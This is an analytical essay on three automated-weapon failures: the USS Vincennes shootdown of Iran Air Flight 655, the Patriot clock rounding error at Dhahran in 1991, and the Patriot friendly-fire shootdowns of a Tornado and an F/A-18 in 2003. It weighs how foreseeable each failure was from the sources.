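The label "F-14" came from an IFF console. When a ship sends an IFF signal, every aircraft in the beam may reply, and the delay of each reply gives that aircraft's distance. The operator's console accepted replies only from a band of distances, called a gate. Selecting an aircraft placed the gate over it, but the gate did not follow the aircraft, so the operator had to move it by hand to keep it on the aircraft.

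The sailor in charge of identification selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, long enough for an aircraft at 320 knots to travel eight miles. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate that picked up identification signals stayed near the airfield, where military aircraft were parked. He then saw code 1100 in Mode II, which the crew's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14.

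A parked aircraft about 47 miles away would normally be too low for its signal to reach a ship, but that morning layers of air near the surface were trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far. Fogarty therefore concluded that the code could have come from a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground. Crist wrote that this account was plausible but that the source could not be verified.

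The mechanism is documented, but its role that day is inferred. This inference is better supported than the one about the renumbering, because Fogarty reconstructed the sailor's use of the console from the tapes. Other evidence against an F-14 is strong. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II. Aegis was also sending its own IFF interrogations automatically and matching the replies to tracks, and throughout the flight it recorded only Mode III, code 6760, for the airliner. The software's record was correct, and the wrong reading came through a console that displayed replies without always tying them to a track.

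Several operators also remembered the airliner's Mode III code as 6675. Fogarty attributes this to imperfect memory. If the operators were right, the console was displaying both codes from another aircraft, which would be consistent with a misplaced gate.

This fault was easier to foresee than the renumbering. Anyone who knew that the gate did not follow the selected aircraft, and that Bandar Abbas had military aircraft, could have predicted false matches on departing airliners. The weather added range, which a forecaster could also have predicted. Fogarty asked the navy to look for a way to make the gate follow the selected aircraft. He also asked for a review of training so that operators would know the strengths and weaknesses of the console's modes, which suggests that some did not.

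### Height on the displays

Rogers watched the battle on large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its height in real time. An operator could read the height as a number on a smaller display at his console. No arrow or word indicated whether the aircraft was climbing, so he had to compare readings. In the last minute the airliner was gaining about 260 feet every ten seconds, so two readings ten seconds apart would have been enough to show that it was climbing.

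The captain rarely used his small display, and his large screen was set to show the boats, so he depended on people to tell him the aircraft's altitude. Everyone who had used the screens knew this limitation, and nobody had to read code to predict that a busy captain would act on a spoken figure. Only the events of 3 July showed that the reported altitude could be changing in the wrong direction for as long as half a minute without anyone correcting it. Crowe recommended considering adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens, and Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the coming changes would include modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

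### The case for human error

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misreported good data. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators.

The cruiser's radio warnings to the airliner are the best evidence that her consoles showed the right altitude. Between 06:49 and 06:52 her sailors broadcast the airliner's height as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, which matches the tapes. They were reading these numbers from consoles in the same room as the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. Crist pointed out that this officer could have checked the reported dive by glancing at the display in front of him. David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, had less advanced equipment,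 but he watched the aircraft climb and judged it an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that, to him, the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He did not pass on his judgment because he assumed that Vincennes had the better picture.

Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a sailor already sure an F-14 was attacking may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. This too is an inference. The specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and Fogarty wrote that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". Later studies also centred on stress, according to Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, whose abstract appears in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight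 655*. She instead examined organisational and contextual factors by statistically analysing the Fogarty report and Senate testimony.

Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation. The sailor who reported the dive was calling out the aircraft's distance and height about once a mile, and he may have swapped the two numbers, or listeners may have mistaken distance for height. The reported figures make this plausible. Crist describes the supposed dive as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate a listener would infer by taking "eleven, ten, nine" miles as thousands of feet. The two numbers were also briefly the same, when the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and 12 miles away. This explanation does not require a second aircraft or a stale track number, and it fits Fogarty's timing better than the renumbering does, but it does not account for the 450 knots.

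The renumbering explanation also assumes accurate data about the strike aircraft, so the finding that the recorded data were correct is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Its weak points are the missing question and the timing. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* uses the conflicting accounts of the shootdown to illustrate how hard it is to reconstruct such events. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2009) announced a talk in which Reuben Pitts, who led the Aegis data analysis for Fogarty, was to counter several myths about the incident, but the notice does not list them.

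The importance of the reported dive is also uncertain. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision by itself, since the aircraft was closing, had left a military airfield and did not answer. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. If Crowe is right, none of the three mechanisms caused the shootdown alone. Even without the label "F-14", he argued, the aircraft would have stayed an "assumed hostile" contact, so the order about tracks from Iran would have had much the same effect.

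### What the sea trials covered

The navy had been testing Aegis for years before Vincennes went to the Gulf. In 1981 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), described a partial version of the system aboard USS Norton Sound and another at a land site in New Jersey. The navy and the manufacturer, RCA, were confident that tracking real aircraft and simulator tests had together proved the system would work against existing and expected threats. The complete system would not operate until the first Aegis cruiser was afloat.

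That cruiser entered service in 1983 before the navy had adequately completed operational testing, according to GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983). GAO urged the Pentagon to review a plan to modify an existing target so that the navy could test Aegis fully, and to approve the plan if it met the need. GAO records that a Pentagon follow-up in January 1985 found that officials had complied.

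Doubts about such testing persisted. Four members of the House of Representatives asked for a wider review, and GAO published *Weapons Testing* (1988), on the quality of operational testing and reporting, on 26 July, 23 days after the shootdown. Time's article on a GAO review of six weapons, including Aegis, reported inconsistencies in the test agencies' stated findings for all six.

These were warnings that nobody had yet established how the system would behave in realistic conditions. They were fair and partly acted on, but too general to count as forecasts of what happened to Flight 655. A better target would have tested whether Aegis could hit an attacking missile, but to expose the gate or the reused number, the navy would have needed an airliner leaving a shared airfield, at least three ships on the network and a captain occupied with something else.

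The crew's own exercises were closer to the conditions they would meet in the Gulf. On 9 May 1988, off the Philippines, Vincennes faced 17 attacking aircraft among other military flights and normal air traffic. Her crew told friend from foe mainly by Mode IV, an IFF mode that Fogarty treats as reliable. An Iranian airliner would not answer in Mode IV, so the exercise did not test whether the crew could identify one. Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include target drones that fly like airliners and use airliners' IFF codes, close to simulated attackers.

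There had already been more specific warnings from the field. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, and the airliner turned as instructed and had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. The command's briefing for newly arrived ships also said that on the military distress frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". A crew who remembered this would have inferred nothing from an aircraft's silence on that frequency. On 3 July Vincennes sent warnings on both that frequency and the civilian one, and Rogers counted the lack of a reply on either among his reasons to fire.

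## The Patriot clock error at Dhahran, 1991

The failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, came from one multiplication in a Patriot battery's computer, which anyone with the code could have checked by hand. The explanations proposed for the Vincennes shootdown depend instead on other ships, unusual weather and what people remembered.

At 8:32 on the evening of 25 February 1991, the warhead of an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a warehouse where American soldiers were living in a suburb of Dhahran. It killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100. The attack caused more American combat casualties than any other incident in the war, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq’s Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. One of the two Patriot batteries in range was out of service, and the other, Alpha Battery, did not fire.

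Alpha Battery's crew knew that a missile was coming. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a seminar paper, reports that a unit ahead of them had tracked the Scud as it passed. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a summary of an Aviation Week article, adds that the crew received the warning by voice and data link but had no target on their screens. The battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, was watching a monitor in his bunker. He could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking the Scud when the missile was about 20 miles from the air base, according to *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991), an Associated Press story drawn from Army documents. The result would have been the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode, because an operator cannot authorise a shot at an object that the software has discarded.

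### How the radar finds a missile again

A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When an echo has the characteristics of a Scud, the software predicts where the object should be at the next look and marks off a region, called the range gate, around that point. The radar then processes only the echoes from inside the gate. An echo there confirms that the object is a Scud. If the gate is empty, the software treats the first echo as a false alarm.

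The software places the gate by taking the missile's last position and adding its velocity multiplied by the time since the last detection. For a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second, a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the gate 200 metres along the missile's path. The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, maintained the software. Its officials said the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent or more, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

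### One tenth in binary

The computer counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second, and this count was exact. To convert it to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., never end, and the computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits.

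GAO published the resulting clock errors but not the stored number. Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) works backwards from them. Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed that the errors after 8 hours and after 100 hours were both very nearly one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Cutting 0.1 off after 23 binary digits gives exactly that proportion. The full calculation is short:

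- stored value of 0.1: 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 = 0.09999990463 (the divisor is 2²³);
- error per tick: 0.1 − 0.09999990463 = 0.00000009537 seconds;
- ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000;
- total error: 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds.

The size of the clock error depends on how many binary digits of 0.1 the software kept. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a popular account of the error, says the software cut 0.1 off after 24 digits. That would give an error of 0.129 seconds after 100 hours, which does not match GAO's figure. Cutting 0.1 off after 23 digits gives errors that match those GAO reports at every running time in its list.

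The programmers could have reduced this error without larger registers. According to Skeel, the software held the result of the multiplication in a pair of registers, so the loss of precision came from the constant 0.1. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023), a set of worked textbook exercises, shows that rounding 0.1 to the nearest available value, instead of cutting it off, would have reduced the error after 100 hours to 0.086 seconds. At 2,000 metres per second, Alpha Battery's gate would still have been 172 metres out, and the system stops tracking at about 137. It would have reached that limit after 80 hours instead of 20.

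### 687 metres or 575

GAO uses two different speeds for the Scud. Its text gives about 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), at which a Scud covers 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. Its table, however, puts the shift after 100 hours at 687 metres, which requires a speed of 2,000 metres per second. The other rows imply about the same speed, so GAO evidently used a higher, rounder number for the table than for the text. That speed is plausible, since Saǧlam takes 4,500 miles per hour (2,012 metres per second) as a Scud's top speed.

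| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at 2,000 m/s (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 | 250% |

The last column does not depend on the choice of speed. It scales up the 20 per cent shift that the Israelis recorded after eight hours. By that measure, Alpha's gate had moved five times as far as the system could tolerate.

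### A half-finished improvement

Skeel did not think the rounding error alone could explain the failure. To place the gate, the software needs only the time between two detections. If both clock readings are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For detections one second apart, that error moves the gate by about 2 millimetres.

He writes that further inquiries cleared this up. The tracking software was about twenty years old, and programmers had modified it several times during the Gulf deployment to cope with fast ballistic missiles. At least one modification added a subroutine that converted clock time to seconds more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them, so the software was subtracting a time converted by the old method from a time converted by the new one. The results after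 100 hours, for two detections one second apart, are as follows.

| Conversion used | Earlier detection (seconds) | Later detection (seconds) | Calculated interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| New method for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old for the earlier, new for the later | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

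In the last row, the software overestimates how long the missile has flown by a third of a second, so it places the gate too far along the missile's path. The programmers could have avoided this by using the new subroutine everywhere or not at all. Using it in only some places made each edited line more accurate but the program as a whole worse.

Skeel does not name the people he asked, and GAO does not mention the subroutine, but the recorded shift supports his account. The Israelis measured a shift of 20 per cent, and the gate would hardly have moved if every conversion had used the same constant. This implies that the mixture, or something with the same effect, was already running in Israel by early February. Saǧlam suggests that the programmers missed some places while trying to correct the Dhahran fault, but the Israelis measured the shift before that correction.

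Haste is a likely reason for the omission. According to Saǧlam, the software had more than a million lines, and Colonel David Heebner, who commanded the American Patriot crews in Israel, said engineers had made wartime changes in two weeks that would normally take two years.

A different design would have made the conversion mistake harmless. Martyn Thomas asked on a system safety mailing list why the software used the time since start-up when the time since the start of the current radar scan would do. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, concludes that the poor conversion and the needless dependence on start-up time were both flaws, and that correcting either would have prevented the error. The software could, for example, have subtracted the two whole-number counts first and converted only the difference, which would have kept the error at a millionth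 of the interval however long the battery had been on.

### Why the flaw looked harmless

The Army had designed Patriot for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, or 670 metres per second. To avoid detection, a battery was meant to operate for only a few hours at one site before moving, and each restart reset the clock to zero. Under those conditions, even the mixed conversion would have had little effect. After four hours, the clock would be off by 0.0137 seconds, which shifts the gate by 9 metres for a target at that top speed.

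In the Gulf the Army placed its batteries in permanent positions to defend airfields, ports and cities. The Scud was about three times as fast as the aircraft the Patriot was originally designed to intercept, and Alpha Battery ran 25 times as long as the four hours in this example. Together, these two factors increase the error from 9 metres to almost 700.

The assumption about short running times may never have been a formal limit. Ladkin points out that GAO does not report whether the system's requirements specified a maximum running time. If they set no maximum, Alpha's crew broke no rule by leaving the battery on. According to the Army documents, most crews shut their computers off briefly after several hours, though not because anyone had told them that long runs impaired tracking.

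Crews also had a reason to keep a battery on. On 16 February a Scud came down in the harbour of Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, while the battery defending the port was undergoing maintenance. But a restart took only 60 to 90 seconds. Three restarts a day would have interrupted cover for less than five minutes in total, and neighbouring batteries could have taken turns restarting.

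### The warnings of February 1991

The dates below come from GAO, except the date of the memo, which comes from The Seattle Times, and the date the cassettes were shipped, which Saǧlam takes from Aviation Week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Patriot Project Office receives Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift of the range gate after 8 hours |
| 16 February | The office releases software that corrects the error |
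| 20 February | An internal Army memo lists the correction among several improvements |
| 21 February | The office tells users that "very long run times" can shift the gate and that new software is on its way |
| 23 February | Cassettes with the new software leave the United States |
| 24 February | The cassettes reach Riyadh |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 February | The software reaches Dhahran |

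The message of 21 February gave no figure for a very long run. Officials told GAO that they had assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail. They also thought the Israeli experience was unusual. Yet they could have calculated a limit from the Israeli data. If the gate shifts 20 per cent in 8 hours and the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50 per cent in 20 hours. GAO found that nobody in the office had done this calculation.

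Accounts differ on whether Patriot operators were warned. The Seattle Times reported in August 1991 that they got no alert because technicians considered the problem minor. GAO, which interviewed the project's officials in the following months, dates the message to 21 February. The two accounts could both be right if the message was a notice about new software that mentioned long running times. Either way, no crew learned that 20 hours was the limit.

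The Army program office later said it had not considered the change significant because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen". No battery was known to have missed a Scud because of the error. The crew at Dhahran had little chance to discover it. If Alpha had been running for at least 100 hours when the Scud arrived, it had last started no later than the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message, and by the next afternoon it could no longer track a Scud. Iraq fired two more missiles at Dhahran early on 23 February, but one was on a harmless path and the other broke up in flight, so a battery that could not track them would have looked the same as one that had no need to fire.

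Delivery was also slow. The Army blamed the time it took to arrange transport in a war zone, and Saǧlam notes that the cassettes did not have the highest priority. Even without the cassettes, a restart at eight on the morning of 25 February would have reduced the shift that evening to about 31 per cent, below the limit.

The clock error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire at the Scud that killed 28 soldiers, but firing might not have saved them. The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) found a strong case that Patriots had hit only 9 per cent of the Scud warheads they engaged, while the Army had high confidence that they had hit 25 per cent.

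### What the recordings found and what the code explained

Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided not to use portable ones because they feared that these might shut the system down. Saǧlam traces this fear to a malfunction that appeared just after someone had plugged in a recorder. He also counts only 14 recorders for the 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel. Israeli commanders did use recorders on the batteries they controlled, and the data they passed to the US Army gave the one useful warning of the fault.

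Testing had not found the error. According to Orr's summary, Patriot tests had still not reproduced the conditions of the failure by June 1991. The error grows with running time, so a short test that begins by restarting the computer cannot reveal it. The Project Office has since run an endurance test to check that long runs cause no other problems. The same kind of test could have revealed the shift before the war, once the mixed conversion was in the software.

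The code was more useful once the recordings had arrived. With the Israeli data, the engineers took only five days to release a correction, which suggests that the cause was easy to trace once they knew what to look for. The code also helped investigators explain the failure afterwards, although Army investigators said they would never know the exact reason for certain. Officials had offered several other explanations. Soon after the attack, one senior officer said that the Scud had begun to tumble and so fell outside the limits for engagement. A retired officer from the project told Aviation Week that the Scud had been flying faster than the software allowed. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* relayed a report that Army investigators blamed the computer, and the Army's eventual wording was "an inexact computer software calculation", according to Air & Space Forces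 Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

GAO's staff examined the assembly-language programs for surveillance, tracking and engagement, along with the machine instructions that caused the error, and confirmed the Army's explanation. With a clock error of 0.34 seconds and a tolerance of 137 metres, the gate would have missed anything faster than about 400 metres per second, so the Scud did not have to be unusually fast for the system to miss it.

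Reading the code beforehand would have been less conclusive. A careful reader of the original program could have spotted the shortened constant and correctly dismissed it, because the errors cancelled. After the wartime changes, the same reader would have had to compare all six or so conversions and notice that they no longer matched. This was possible, and would have given the exact rate at which the gate moved. Hefley (1992), in *Re: Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a contribution to an online discussion of the GAO report, argues that the essential problems had nothing to do with the programming language or the hardware, and that it was not clear the Army's program office understood what long running times would mean in the field. The office could have worked out from the code that a battery could run for 20 hours before the gate moved too far, but it had to learn from the American crews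 that they were leaving theirs on for days.

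## Patriot and the aircraft shot down in Iraq, 2003

The Army corrected Patriot's clock error in 1991, and Patriot batteries did better against missiles during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the places they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard.

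The Army had sent the batteries to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. In the first shootdown, the software classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. In the second, by Hawley's account, it tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist.

### The Tornado, 22 March

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet at 23:48 GMT. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. They had about a minute to decide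 and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its limits were very broad because they covered the many types found worldwide. If, for example, one type flew at 300 metres per second and descended at 10 degrees, and another flew at 1,000 metres per second and dived at 50 degrees, a rule with one range for speed and one for angle would have to accept everything between those values, including combinations that neither missile ever flew. Each added type can widen the ranges further. The real limits are secret, but the Tornado fell inside them as it started down towards its base.

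The board thought the criteria "should have been much tauter" and should have fitted the known threat from Iraq. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, suggests they were broader because armies station Patriot units around the world and the software has to recognise any missile that may be fired at them. Narrower limits for Iraq would have protected more friendly aircraft, but a missile that intelligence had overlooked could have reached the radar.

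The battery depended almost entirely on IFF to correct a wrong classification. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 set had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF set, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the failure.

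Most of the information needed to foresee this accident was on paper beforehand. The Army and its contractor had the classification limits, the air command had the speeds and heights for returning aircraft, and the land command knew where its batteries were. The Tornado was following the published procedure, which did not take the batteries' positions into account. An analyst with all three documents could have run the approach through the classification rule and found that, at least on that approach, the software would class an aircraft that did not answer an IFF query as a missile. The failed transponder was the only surprise, and exercises over the previous fifteen years had shown that IFF often failed.

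*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The difference matters for prevention because repairing the transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the next one to approach without a transponder signal would still have met the rule. The board also found that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to engage early and trust the system.

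Soon afterwards a British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, told reporters that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement", according to UPI (2003). Within days, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. UPI, citing the Washington Post, reported that the Patriot crew had taken cover from artillery fire and left the battery in automatic mode. Dobb knew the new rules when he predicted how the weapon would behave, and his prediction held for about ten days.

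### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that commanders wanted a second look before any shot. The software could stay in automatic mode and keep classifying tracks, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

| Mode | Ballistic-missile track | Launchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | yes | standby | holds fire |
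| Automatic | yes | ready | fires unless someone stops it |
| Automatic | no | ready | holds fire |
| Semi-automatic | yes | ready | waits for an operator |

On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot displays showed a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters wanted the batteries prepared to fire, and ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so his order moved them from the first row of the table to the second, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

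This was the easiest failure in Patriot's record to predict from the written logic. Predicting it required no information about weather, transponder faults or other aircraft. Commanders had added a safeguard to a rule-based system, and it changed the meaning of a routine order. Anyone who knew the mode and the purpose of standby could have worked out that "ready" now meant "fire" whenever a missile track was on the display. There is no record of anyone pointing this out during the ten days the new arrangement was in force.

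The cause of the missile track is less clear. Hawley writes that the track was false, that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars, and that the F/A-18 merely happened to be nearby. The Patriot missile, a PAC-3, destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker in the final approach. In his account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the aircraft. Press reports of the official findings differ from Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries misidentified the jet itself as a missile and that the published summary did not explain why. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, notes that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings.

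*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Dallas television journalist who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, gives a fuller version from unnamed Army sources. By their account, several batteries were tracking the supposed missile, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. An operator could have opened another page of data to see whether the object was as fast as a missile or as slow as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another crew's display changed White's lead aircraft from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. That crew had more time, and its officers examined the flight data and held fire despite an order to launch.

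Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, offered a mechanism that could reconcile the two versions. His paper *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* describes two similar radars in the same mode tracking one aircraft. One radar may receive an echo of the other's pulse, treat it as its own, and so miscalculate the aircraft's distance. If the two radars' pulses are 100 microseconds apart, the false object appears about 15 kilometres from the real one. If that interval changes by 10 microseconds every second, the false object seems to move at 1,500 metres per second, a plausible speed for a ballistic missile. (These figures are illustrative.) Postol also suggested that the software matched such false targets with real aircraft nearby, as MIT Technology Review reported. In that case both versions would be partly right, because the aircraft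 was real but the missile was not.

If the software measured the jet correctly and still called it a missile, its classification limits were wrong. If interference made the jet's speed and path look like a missile's, the classification rule may have worked as intended on false data, and stricter limits might not have helped. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, told Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the radar should be able to distinguish an aircraft from a missile, but he was unsure whether the programmers had written the software to make proper use of the radar's information. The evidence to settle the matter may not exist. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board found that data on the 2003 incidents were often too thin to determine the exact causes.

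### Before the war

A common defence of Patriot is that such faults appeared only in combat. The record from exercises, tests and earlier deployments contradicts it.

| Date | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Green Flag exercise | Patriots "fired" on friendly jets that strayed into missile zones 50 per cent of the time with IFF and radio jammed, and 6 per cent with IFF restored |
| January 1991 | Gulf War | Batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at false targets |
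| August 1993 | Test in crowded airspace | "Unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide |
| March 2000 | Joint field evaluation | Patriot targeted friendly aircraft on two occasions |
| April 2002 | Exercise | Simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces |
| Early 2003 | Jordan and Kuwait | False missile tracks on Patriot displays |

UPI got the 1988 figures from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major. The 1993 verdict comes from a 1996 National Research Council report, and the 2000 and 2002 entries come from a Joint Forces Command spokesperson whom Boese quotes. The two Green Flag rates show how much the system depended on IFF. They apply to jets that had strayed, so they can't be applied to all 41,000 coalition flights of 2003. But the conditions behind the first rate closely resemble the Tornado's, since neither the exercise jets nor the Tornado could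 answer an IFF query.

Patriot's false targets in 1991 are the closest precedent for the F/A-18 shootdown. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists 20 false detections between 18 and 23 January. Patriot's radar was open at the back, so signals from airborne radar aircraft, jamming pods, airport radars and communications equipment leaked in. Software flaws let the computer process these signals as targets. In the first days of the air war, Patriot fired automatically, and soldiers had no part in the decision. Units later switched to manual engagement, while engineers changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the radars. The Department found no launches at false targets after 23 January.

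The fault did first appear in combat, but in 1991, twelve years before a similar one killed anyone. Hawley describes the close calls that year as anecdotal and says nothing out of the ordinary happened. The Department's figures are more alarming. More than twenty launches with no real target in six days, while other aircraft were in the sky, are a good example of what interference and automatic mode can do together.

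The warning signs reappeared before the invasion. Riggs was in a Patriot headquarters in Kuwait when a contractor's employee ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. He watched an officer write daily reports on false missile tracks for higher command, and heard the battalion's commander demand an explanation from the contractor. A battery in Jordan had met the same problem earlier. An internal Army document written after the war admitted that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that sharing the information could have reduced the problem. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports hundreds of false tracks before and during the invasion, but it relies on Riggs's reporting, so it is not a second source.

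The formal tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. The Pentagon's test office had only one flight simulator for Patriot's main operational test, so it could test only one battery at a time, according to its entry for 2004, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. Testing a single battery could not reveal interference between neighbouring radars, or show what happens when battalion headquarters gives an order to several batteries whose mode it has misremembered. The contractor's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the false tracks for training either.

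### Who warned of what

The IFF problem is the best documented. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", that many training exercises had shown the same thing, and that it remained puzzled why the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a 2003 Army briefing also reported that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in Southwest Asia, partly because repeated queries overloaded their transponders. Both documents came after the shootdowns, but the National Research Council's report came seven years before them, and the exercises ran for more than a decade. The forecast was specific enough for planners to act on. They could have kept returning aircraft that did not answer IFF queries out of the batteries' reach,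 or given them safe corridors, as the Defense Science Board recommended afterwards.

Researchers had already tested a delay before firing as a way to reduce fratricide. A paper at a 1995 simulation workshop found that friendly aircraft strayed from their expected path for between 30 and 79 seconds while in Patriot's range, whereas hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86 per cent and let no more hostile aircraft through. This remedy would not have transferred directly to the Tornado, because the software had identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and a crew that expects a missile to arrive in about a minute cannot wait that long to fire.

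The evidence for the warning about automatic mode comes mainly from Hawley. His 1992 paper was unpublished, and the public version appeared as an Army Research Laboratory report in 2005, after the shootdowns and after he had helped investigate them. Readers cannot tell from the 2005 version how much the 1992 draft contained. Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and he says a warrant officer on the investigating team told him it "predicted everything that happened". The account of that conversation also comes from Hawley, though he published it when others involved could have contradicted him.

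Hawley also admits the limits of such predictions. He writes that human factors specialists can predict very well what kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but that their ability to predict when and how often is very weak. He warned that people would trust the automation too much and lose track of what it was doing. That fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the officer who readied the launchers, but it does not cover the broad missile criteria, the dead transponder or the interference between radars. A specialist who urges caution over every automated weapon will also be right about the ones that fail, and Hawley does not say how many of his warnings were not borne out. His testimony is good evidence that an informed person expected trouble from automatic mode, but not of how precise that expectation was.

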